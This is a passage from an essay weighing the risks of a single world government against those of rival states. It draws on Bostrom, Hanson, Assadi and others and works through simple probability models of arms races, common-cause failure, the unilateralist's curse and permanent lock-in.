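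Their argument starts with the fact that computers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose a regime stores its founding values in three places, compares the copies once a year, and corrects any copy wherever it differs from the other two. If each copy has a one in a million chance per year of an error at a given position, the chance that two or more copies have an error there in the same year is about three in a trillion. Human institutions preserve values much less reliably. If each generation passed on its values with 99 per cent fidelity, only about two-thirds would be left after forty generations.

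However, preserving a text does not preserve its meaning. The words of the US First Amendment have not changed since 1791, but judges now read much broader protection for free speech into them. With AGI, a regime might solve this by preserving the interpreter along with the text. It could keep a copy of the original AI system, ask it how to apply the founding values to a new case, and check later versions against it. Keeping many copies in different places would also protect the system from a fire or an earthquake.

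Hanson's worry and Caplan's both bear on this question. A system that never changed its methods would become less suited to its circumstances over time, but one that could redesign itself freely might change its goals by accident. AGI would make permanent tyranny possible only if it could keep the goals fixed while the methods improved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is feasible in principle. Nobody has yet run an institution this way for even a decade, and a dictator would have no safe way to test whether the system would still follow his wishes a century after his death.

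### Would decay set people free?

Decay would probably limit how long a tyranny run by people could last. But it would help the population only if it ended the government's power to oppress them before it destroyed what they needed to live. This is roughly what happened in the Soviet Union, where the state lost control in 1991 while most of its power stations, schools and hospitals still worked. Many people became much poorer, but they could travel, publish and vote.

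North Korea decayed in the opposite order. During the famine of the 1990s, its factories stopped and its food distribution broke down, but the government kept putting the army first and stayed in power. A world government could do the same for a very long time, since there would be no outside power to exploit its weakness. Better surveillance would make this outcome more likely, because a regime could control its people with a smaller share of a shrinking economy.

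Decay could also break the singleton up into rival states, and the corrective processes that Bostrom describes could then resume. But the break-up might be violent. The Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in four new countries. Three of them gave the weapons up within five years, under pressure from the United States and Russia. If a world government fell apart, its generals and governors would have to divide its weapons without any outside power to help them agree.

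In the worst case, everything that people depended on would fail along with the government. In the passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord judges a tyranny by what humanity could still do afterwards. If all of humanity's chances of a good future remained open, the tyranny was a dark age, however long it lasted. If people were by then much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to recover, it was an existential catastrophe, even though the regime had ended.

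One of the researchers on the ageing of states told the University of Exeter that some past societies recovered from deep crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. A bad singleton might prevent such reinvention until it was too late, because the people most able to carry it out would look like a threat to its supremacy.

Outside help has also mattered for recovery after a collapse. When Roman rule in Britain ended in the early fifth century, people there stopped using coins for everyday trade and largely gave up building in stone. Skills came back partly from across the Channel. In the 670s, the English abbot Benedict Biscop sent to Gaul for craftsmen to make glass windows for his new monastery, because nobody in his part of Britain knew how. After a world government collapsed, there might be nowhere outside it to turn for help. A region that had kept its own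 engineers, seed stores and records could perhaps help the others, but a singleton that feared secession would have good reason to stop any region from becoming self-sufficient.

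## What can a unified order prevent that rival states cannot?

A world government might decay or turn cruel, but Bostrom thinks a good singleton could offer a lot by solving four coordination problems he identifies, the first of which is arms races.

### An arms race between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each produce 10 units of wealth a year, and an army costs 3 units. A state with an army can take 5 units from a neighbour without one, but if both have armies, neither can take anything. The table shows each state's final wealth, with A's first.

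| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A arms** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 with an army. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B is unarmed, and 7 instead of 5 if B is armed. B reasons the same way, so both arm. Even if they never fight, each ends up with 7 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had stayed unarmed.

A government above both states could deter them from arming by fining any state that does. Any fine over 2 would make arming a net loss. The two states might also avoid arming without a government if they expect to remain neighbours for many years. A state that breaks a promise not to arm gains 2 in the first year, but once its neighbour has armed too, it loses 3 in every later year. The promise can therefore hold, as long as the cheated state survives to respond.

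The Cold War superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Bostrom estimates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. But from the mid-1960s each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly from submarines its enemy could not find, so neither had much to gain by striking first.

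Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first could have destroyed the other side and survived, and each side would have known that the other knew this too. He calls this "safe first strike". It may not be far-fetched, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the Americans once knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

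Nobody knows how much luck the world needed to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War. President Kennedy estimated that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. If they are right, rival states can handle even nuclear weapons fairly well, and a singleton would add less safety than it seems to.

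### A race to settle space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines settlers who colonize a star and then send ships to stars further out. If nobody can enforce ownership of empty stars, whoever arrives first gets them. After many rounds, only settlers who travel at the highest speed they can sustain remain at the frontier.

Even a small difference in speed matters over such distances. Settlers who travel at 51 per cent of the speed of light will be 100 light-years ahead of those at 50 per cent after ten thousand years. If the slower group fell behind because it spent part of its wealth on living well, its way of life disappears from the frontier. Settlers who turn whatever they find into more ships claim the stars, even if nobody at the start wanted the stars used that way.

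A late agreement would be hard to enforce. In an email discussion of the paper, Hanson noted that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The rules would therefore have to be in force before the ships left. Hanson (2008) similarly writes that our descendants' behaviour in space depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

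The model has weak points. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders of settled regions and barely affect the interiors. Hanson doubted that this would last but admitted that somebody would have to model it. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops over many generations, which gives selection plenty of time. Ships that crossed enormous distances in one journey would need few generations, so competition might favour other strategies.

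This is the most speculative of the four gains. It would also require a government able to hold back every ship, and such a government could forbid settlement altogether, which is one of Hanson's fears about world government.

### When one group pulls far ahead

Bostrom also worries that a state, an elite or even one person might get a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to about 15 per cent during the Industrial Revolution. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI suggests that a similar leap could take a country from 15 to 95 per cent.

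The winner of a contest between rival states might form a singleton itself, so if people don't agree on a singleton, somebody may impose one. Suppose ten states each have a one in ten chance of winning 100 units of wealth, and the losers get nothing. On average each gets 10, the same as from an equal split. But going from nothing to 10 matters far more than going from 90 to 100, so all ten should prefer the split.

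That holds only while nobody knows who will win. Once one state has a 60 per cent chance, it can expect 60 on average and is unlikely to accept 10. By then the others will want an agreement much more, but they will have less to offer. An agreed singleton could prevent this outcome only if states formed it before the danger looked urgent.

### When competition decides the future

The last benefit Bostrom lists concerns evolution, which favours whatever spreads, whether or not anyone values it. He suggests that a singleton could deliberately change which traits and practices succeed. Assadi develops the underlying worry, using the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

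Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

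Farming also made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, so an unchosen future can turn out well in the end. Assadi leaves open how good or bad another one would be. He mentions Bostrom's extreme case, in which minds running on computers compete for work and those that work best make the most copies of themselves. If consciousness did not help them work, they might gradually lose it, and the economy would continue with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

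Modern states keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that they can keep doing this only for now. People today live far above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate bad practices. If growth and invention slowed, it could eliminate more of them.

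He names three conditions that could stop it:

- **A world government** could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but that people do not want.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could let independent states agree on such a ban and enforce it among themselves.
- **A strong defensive advantage** could let a community ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

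None of these is a sure solution. A world government that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. The defensive advantage might also come too late. Assadi cites Carl Shulman's argument that a group with good values could compete as hard as everyone else and start living by those values once it was safe. But competition can change what people value, so by then the group might no longer hold those values.

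If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three, its probability is at least the chance of no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong coordination given that, and by the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. Assadi supplies no figures, but 70, 60 and 50 per cent, for example, would give 21 per cent. Getting below 1 per cent would take about 20 per cent for each, so the formula mainly shows how confident somebody must be to dismiss the danger. People who doubt that uncontrolled competition always leads somewhere unwanted can reasonably choose a lower figure.

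### The urn of inventions

A new weapon could do its damage in days, whereas farming took thousands of years to spread. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and he thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck.

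Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Any science student could then have destroyed a city. Governments could have tried to confiscate all glass, but many cities would probably have been destroyed first.

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a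 few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The protection people would need depends on the invention. If it let individuals destroy cities and one person in a million were willing to, there would be about eight thousand such people worldwide. The threat of punishment would not stop them, so the police would have to catch them before they acted. If the invention instead made it safe for a state to strike first, better policing at home would not help, because the states themselves would be the danger. An authority above them would have to order disarmament and send inspectors.

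Preventing a much worse form of global warming would require an authority that could make every state cut its emissions, but not constant surveillance, because the authority could punish polluters afterwards. Preventing the spread of an easily made germ that could kill billions might require both, because everyone would be in danger if even one state refused to monitor its laboratories and citizens. Neither would help if an experiment that every careful scientist thought was safe destroyed the planet, since a world government would have approved it too.

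Bostrom describes what thorough policing might look like. Everyone wears a device around the neck that continuously records sound and video. Software flags suspicious behaviour to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

He does not recommend building the system or judge whether such powers would be good overall. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. But he doubts that people could safely wait for proof of the danger, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

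### Could the protection be worse than the danger?

Bostrom makes much of the case against these powers in his own paper. A world authority would be a single point of failure, and he uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that the next ruler only has to switch on. That ruler could use cameras meant for finding bomb-makers to find anyone planning a protest.

The authority might also keep the weapons it was supposed to protect people from. Bostrom suggests that it could hold a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break free. It would then have good reason to keep improving its weapons and to stop others from developing defences against them.

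A government that has the power to solve a problem may still not use it. Many governments subsidise farming that drains their own groundwater, although they could stop without asking another state. The subsidies help a small group that lobbies hard for them and cost everyone else only a little. A world government could face the same lobbying on a larger scale.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, shares the fear of living under "Big Brother" but asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. He would want strong privacy guarantees, outside oversight, and work divided among bodies with different motives. Bostrom has a similar idea for a system that runs only if several independent parties consent. But such safeguards would be hard to maintain under a singleton, which could overrule every one of those parties.

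Better defences could make much of this surveillance unnecessary. Nielsen proposes an alternative to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which such ruinous inventions are extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He also points out that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less of a threat where people have fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Good vaccines and clean indoor air might similarly reduce the threat from an engineered germ.

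Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, but he now takes seriously the possibility that it is vulnerable. He also warns that markets provide too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Bostrom also wants inventors to work on protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he does not think this is enough when attack keeps its advantage over defence.

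Defence also takes longer than attack, because an attacker needs to release a germ only once and a vaccine has to reach billions of people. In January 2020, scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but most countries had not given any doses by the end of the year, when the official death toll was about 1.8 million. Faster production could shorten this delay a great deal, so defence looks promising against disease. Nobody has found comparable protection for a city under nuclear attack.

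### What treaties can do without a world government

Assadi recounts how fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya in the 1970s divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules without help from the state.

States have managed something similar with CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Manufacturers had substitutes, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with states that stayed outside. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again. The next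 year, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its main members, from secretly building up the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed bad meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and a germ weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory.

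Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that states joining an environmental treaty should pay a deposit, which they lose if they break the rules. Deposits could work for arms control too. In the arms-race table, a state gains 2 by breaking the agreement, so a deposit of 3 is enough if others always notice. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than 4. But if cheating could win a state control of the world, no deposit it could afford would be enough, and it would soon be strong enough to take the money back.

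Technology might make inspection easier, but states would have to trust it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked harmless but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A state using it could claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Treaties are therefore a good substitute for a singleton when others can detect cheating and still have time to respond. Pollution usually meets this test. So do many arms races, and treaties are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. A first strike that is safe for the attacker does not meet it, and neither does a secret project that could give one group a decisive advantage, because the others might learn of the breach only after they had lost. In Hanson's model, others also cannot punish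 settlers who have a long lead. States can ban particular practices that nobody wants, but such bans would have to hold for as long as competition lasted to prevent an evolutionary future.

In these harder cases, the states would need a body that could enforce its decisions against any of them. Assadi would call such a body a world government. Bostrom's argument requires only that it have power over the gravest dangers, so it could leave taxes, schools and most laws to its members.

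### How the same competition corrects and endangers

In the first of the five corrective processes that Bostrom lists, societies with a stronger system overtake those with a weaker one, even when people live worse under the stronger system. Farming spread this way. The process also depends on rulers' fear of falling behind. That fear gave Gorbachev a reason to reform the Soviet economy, but it had earlier led Soviet leaders to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

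The spread of technology also brings both benefits and dangers. Foreign fertiliser plants helped China feed its people, but North Korea obtained foreign centrifuges for enriching uranium. Spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, although Bostrom says it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

Emigration helped to start that race. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, left Germany that year to escape the Nazis, and Albert Einstein gave up his home there for the same reason. In 1939 they warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. They could do this because another powerful state had taken them in, and that state went on to build the bomb first.

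## How can the two kinds of risk be compared?

A singleton could prevent some of the disasters that rival states bring on each other, but its failure would affect everyone and might be permanent. A simple model can show what the choice between these risks depends on. Its inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

### How many people a failure reaches

Suppose any government has a probability p of failing disastrously. The average share of people living under failed governments is then p, whether there is one state or many. But the chance that everyone lives under a failed government at the same time is p for a singleton and p^N for N states that fail independently. For the ten states in the earlier example, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, that chance is one in ten billion.

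The world could be in serious trouble long before every state had failed. Suppose humanity could not recover once more than half its people lived under failed governments. A singleton would still have a 10 per cent chance of reaching that point. With the ten independent states, at least six would have to fail together, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000.

In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), the economist Raaj Sah compares leaders to investment managers. One manager investing a whole fortune will earn the same on average as ten managers investing a tenth each, if they are all equally able. But the single manager's results will vary more, about three times as much if the ten work independently. Sah adds that a very bad result can do lasting harm. When a country's credit rating collapses, for example, it may have to abandon projects and pay more to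 borrow for years, so one bad dictator can hold an economy back long after his rule ends.

Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested this idea on growth rates. They found that growth varied more under centralised rule, both between countries and within them, and that the best and worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. This is good evidence about concentrating power among a few people, but a singleton need not concentrate power that way. A democratic world republic could divide authority among thousands of people, and its performance might vary less than a small dictatorship's.

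A society that depends on a few leaders also has more reason to choose them carefully. If this care reduced a singleton's chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent, fewer people on average would live under failed governments than in the world of rival states. Sah accepts that selection on merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but he doubts that it can reduce the risk this much. People learn to pass the tests with coaching, and the tests change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. A larger group of leaders is more likely to include some who already have the ability that turns out to matter.

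### Shared causes of failure

The figure of one in ten billion leaves out common-cause failures. Engineers have a standard way to include them, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain it in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. In this model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that disables all the units together. The chance that all N fail is then roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)^N.

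If β is 0.1 and p is still 10 per cent, the first term is 1 per cent and the second is negligible. A small shared risk therefore makes total failure about a hundred million times more likely, but still only a tenth as likely as under a singleton.

Once there are a few states, making them less alike does far more to lower the chance that they all fail than adding others. That chance is about 1.8 per cent with two states, about 1.1 per cent with three, and still 1 per cent with a hundred. Halving the shared risk would bring the last figure down to about half a per cent.

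Rausand and Lundteigen describe two pressure sensors that measure through the same opening in a pipe. If dirt blocks the opening, both sensors stop working, and a third sensor there would stop too. They add that units can also fail together when they share a design, software, staff or procedures. Separating the units and building them differently both make this less likely. Governments can likewise fail together if they rely on the same school of economic advice or the same supplier of essential software.

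One checklist in an industrial safety standard gives a β of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors. Nobody has measured β for governments, but it could well be higher because states deliberately copy each other. Copying is also one of Bostrom's corrective processes, so states that learn quickly from their neighbours may recover sooner from their own mistakes but also copy more of their neighbours' mistakes.

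However, the beta-factor model overstates the chance that every state fails together, because it assumes that a shared cause brings down every unit. The Great Depression helped destroy democracy in Germany and several other European countries, but democracy survived in Britain, Sweden and the United States. If each state had an independent one in five chance of surviving a shared shock, and its total risk stayed the same, the chance that all ten fail would drop from 1 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

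### When one state's mistake harms everyone

Some failures spread beyond the state that commits them. If any one state's failure would ruin the whole world, ten states are more dangerous than one. If each of N states independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10 per cent, that chance is about 65 per cent for ten states, against 10 per cent for a singleton.

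A ruinous farm policy mostly hurts the country that adopts it, but an escaped engineered germ could hurt everyone. In the example with ten states, the chance of worldwide ruin matches the singleton's 10 per cent when roughly one failure in ten spreads to the whole world. If a larger fraction spreads, a divided world is riskier than a singleton by this measure. New weapons and other dangerous inventions would tend to raise that fraction.

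The same formula appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper considers cases where any party can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, so everyone gets the cooling.

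This happens even if every country wants only what is best for the world. In the model, each country's estimate of a plan's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose a harmful plan has a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each country then has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the plan for a good one. The chance that at least one country makes this mistake and acts is about 50 per cent with four countries and about 97 per cent with twenty.

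A single decision-maker would go wrong only 16 per cent of the time. Five countries that judged independently, held a majority vote and obeyed the result would go wrong about 3 per cent of the time, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. But a country might not obey. Bostrom and colleagues consider a fifth country that wants to vote but will carry out the project whatever the result. A world of rival states has no way to stop such a country if it is strong enough, while a singleton that held votes among its regions could stop a region that defied the result.

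Countries could also protect everyone by becoming more cautious. In one version of the model, a country that knows it is one of two should act only if its own estimate of the plan's value is above 0.54. If it is one of four, the threshold rises to 1. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the common view that the curse affects all agents who can act alone. Agents who raise their thresholds in this way can avoid it, but each must know roughly how many others face the same choice and trust them to be just as careful.

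Unilateral action also makes it more likely that a good plan goes ahead. Suppose the plan's true value is +1 and each country has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. A singleton would reject the plan 16 per cent of the time, but all five independent countries would do so only about once in 10,000 times. Columbus benefited from this when the Portuguese king turned him down, because he could ask other rulers. The advantage disappears if a plan needs every country's consent. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and if each had the same 16 per cent chance of error, at least one would wrongly block a good resolution about 58 per cent of the time.

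Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to conform. Mavericks and dissidents often did good that their contemporaries tried to prevent. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies suppressed independent action so heavily that the unilateralist’s curse moved them closer to the right amount of it.

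The critics are probably right about most past cases, but those cases were all survivable, and nobody would be left to record one that wasn't. When Thomas Austin released about a dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, they multiplied and ruined huge areas of farmland, but the country survived. Letting many parties try things is a good rule when one success can spread and each failure stays small, but a terrible one when a single failure could kill everyone.

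### Adding time and recovery

So far the model covers a single moment. Suppose that a healthy state fails with probability p each year and a failed one recovers with probability r. In the long run, as many states fail each year as recover. If x is the share of failed states, then (1 − x)p = xr, so x = p/(p + r). With a 1 per cent chance of failure and a 5 per cent chance of recovery, one sixth of states are failed at any time.

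Engineers use the same calculation for machines. PTC, a software company, gives the example of a machine that runs for 50 hours on average and then takes 10 hours to repair, so it is out of order a sixth of the time.

For a singleton, x is the share of time that everyone spends under a failed government. If a singleton failed as often as a state but had only a 1 per cent chance of recovering each year, it would spend half its time in failure. To bring that share back down to a sixth, it would have to fail a fifth as often, or about once every 500 years instead of once a century.

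A singleton could recover more slowly because it would lack help and pressure from other states, and because it might choose its leaders badly for longer. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations in which managers appoint other managers, and finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people make the appointments. The ability of the person at the top affects many appointments, so an incapable leader fills many posts badly, including those of the people who will make the next appointments.

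### When failure is permanent

Recovery cannot help after an irrecoverable failure. If the yearly risk of one is q, the chance of avoiding it for t years is (1 − q)^t. Even a small yearly risk becomes large over several centuries:

| Yearly risk | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1 per cent** | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| **0.5 per cent** | 78% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |

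Suppose a singleton has a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of locking in a disastrous regime, while a world of rival states has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of destroying itself. The singleton then has an 8 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for 500 years, and the world of rival states has a 61 per cent chance. If the two risks are swapped, the singleton looks far safer.

Over long periods, a difference in permanent risk can outweigh a large difference in recoverable failures. Suppose that rival states are in recoverable failure a sixth of the time and face a permanent risk of 0.5 per cent a year. The singleton is in recoverable failure half the time but has a permanent risk of only 0.1 per cent a year. At first, people are much more likely to live under a decent government among rival states. After about 127 years, the singleton gives them the better chance, because the world of rival states is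 more likely to have been lost for good. After 500 years, the chance is about 30 per cent under the singleton and 7 per cent among rival states.

Recoverable failures therefore reduce the good years by a roughly constant share, while the risk of irrecoverable failure keeps adding up. Over a few decades, the corrective processes can determine which order is better, but over many centuries the comparison depends almost entirely on each order's rate of irrecoverable failure.

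The rival states' rate includes war, dangerous inventions, and some of the risk of a bad singleton, because one state might conquer all the others and establish a tyranny that nobody can remove. The singleton's rate includes lock-in and any decay so severe that people could not rebuild. Asteroids and other natural dangers affect both rates, though a singleton may be better or worse at preparing for them.

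Nobody knows either rate precisely. Caplan guesses that if the world became one country, the chance of lasting tyranny within a thousand years would be 25 per cent, or about 0.03 per cent a year. Anyone who accepts this guess should ask whether unity would reduce the other permanent risks by more than 0.03 percentage points a year. A careful person could easily be wrong about those risks by a factor of ten, which is more than enough to reverse the answer.

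The yearly risks may also change over time. Suppose the rival states face a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent for one dangerous century, and none afterwards because they have developed good defences. Their chance of surviving is about 61 per cent. If a singleton faces a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving falls to the same level after 500 years and then keeps falling. A permanent government is therefore a poor remedy for a temporary danger unless its own risk also falls with time.

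### The transition and what survives it

The model treats both worlds as already existing, so it leaves out the risk of turning the present world into a singleton. That transition could start the war that unity was supposed to prevent. If, as before, unity reduced the yearly permanent risk from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the benefit over 50 years would justify a transition with up to an 18 per cent chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. Over 500 years, it would seem to justify one with an 87 per cent chance.

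Acting on the second figure would be reckless, because the risk of catastrophe during the transition would be immediate, while the benefits would depend on two guesses staying right for five centuries. A peaceful agreement would be much less risky than conquest, so the case for a singleton depends heavily on how it comes about.

The model also counts every order that avoids irrecoverable failure as equally good. Suppose that a singleton has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 years and the rival states an 8 per cent chance. If life under the singleton were only a tenth as good, its expected value would be about three-quarters that of the rival states. A singleton would not have to be cruel to make life that much worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom worries that people under constant observation would become bland and conventional, and that a world government might never allow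 the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

The permanent failures may also differ in how bad they are. Human extinction would end all suffering as well as all happiness, but a lasting tyranny could make billions of lives worse than not living at all. Anyone who thinks this likely should count a tyranny as a greater loss than extinction and insist on a lower risk of it. But some tyrannies would still allow many people a tolerable private life, and most of those people would presumably prefer it to death.

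### The value of waiting

Rival states can unite later if they find good reasons to, but a singleton may be unable to separate again. States therefore have a reason to remain divided for now, even when unity looks slightly better. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose a proposed singleton has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, with a value of 100, and a 40 per cent chance of turning out badly, with a value of −100. Its expected value is 20. If staying divided forever is worth 10, uniting now is better than never uniting. But if people could wait thirty years and learn whether the design works, they would unite if it did and stay divided if it did not. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64.

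Waiting helps only if people learn something. If they learned nothing in thirty years, they would face the same gamble and would have spent those extra years in danger. They might learn from smaller unions or from world bodies with limited powers, but neither could fully show how an authority would behave once nobody could remove it.

The other weakness of waiting is that somebody worse may unite the world in the meantime. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that some state or group takes control of everything, the chance of this happening within 200 years is about 87 per cent. Remaining divided would then postpone the choice, and might leave it to a conqueror. In the example above, if someone else imposed a bad singleton with a value of −100, waiting would still be the better choice as long as the chance of this during the thirty years was below about 27 per cent.

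New technology could raise that chance quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from work in progress, suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. This would require a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. It also lists less dramatic possibilities, such as competitors soon catching up.

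Bostrom adds that states cannot count on uniting quickly once they see a danger. Negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The superpowers feared nuclear destruction for much of the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. States that want to keep the option of uniting may therefore have to do much of the work in advance, such as agreeing on inspections and on who would control an emergency force.

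But every state can claim that if it does not unite the world first, a worse state will. The claim is sometimes true, yet the state most likely to act on it is the one that thinks most highly of its own rule. This is the unilateralist's curse again. If each of ten states has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should take control for everyone's good, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will do so.

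The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. He realised that a chain reaction in uranium could make a very powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so he told colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

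## Could a unified order keep competition and exit within itself?

A singleton might be able to reproduce within its own borders much of what would be lost without rival states. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies to reduce the risk of going bad. He adds that a superintelligent machine running a singleton might deliberately increase the diversity within it if that served the machine's goals. He gives no details, but political thinkers have proposed several designs that might work, and large states have tried something similar.

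### Which of the five processes could work inside a singleton

Suppose a singleton consists of ten regions under a central authority, and each region sets its own taxes, runs its own schools and manages its own economy. If one region adopts a ruinous farm policy, harvests in the other nine keep growing. Farmers in the failing region can see the difference and leave, and the centre can replace the region's government. The table compares these checks on a bad region with what would work against a bad centre.

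| Process | Against a bad region | Against a bad centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Overtaking** | Other regions grow faster and attract its firms and workers | No rival government can overtake the centre |
| **Invasion or intervention** | The centre can remove the region's rulers | Nobody outside can remove the centre |
| **Emigration** | People can move to another region | People can escape some local policies but not the centre's power |
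| **Technology from elsewhere** | Other regions can share their inventions | Nobody can supply what the centre has banned everywhere |
| **Example** | People can see a better-run region | People can compare regions, but have only history for comparing central governments |

In the American South, the freedom to move elsewhere in the country was not enough to end segregation. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black Americans left southern states that segregated them and kept most of them from voting. Southern employers lost a great deal of cheap labour, but segregation outlasted most of the migration, and ending it took federal intervention. After Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the share of eligible Black residents of Mississippi who were registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent in roughly two years.

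A century earlier, the same federation had closed off escape from one state to another. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Perhaps 30,000 escaped to Canada, where American law did not apply. Somin wants a world of separate countries because if a world government passed such a law, people would have no other country to escape to.

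### Experiments in American states

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described American states as laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. That year Wisconsin passed the first state unemployment insurance law. In 1935 Congress taxed employers nationwide but waived most of the tax in states that had their own schemes, and by 1937 every state had one.

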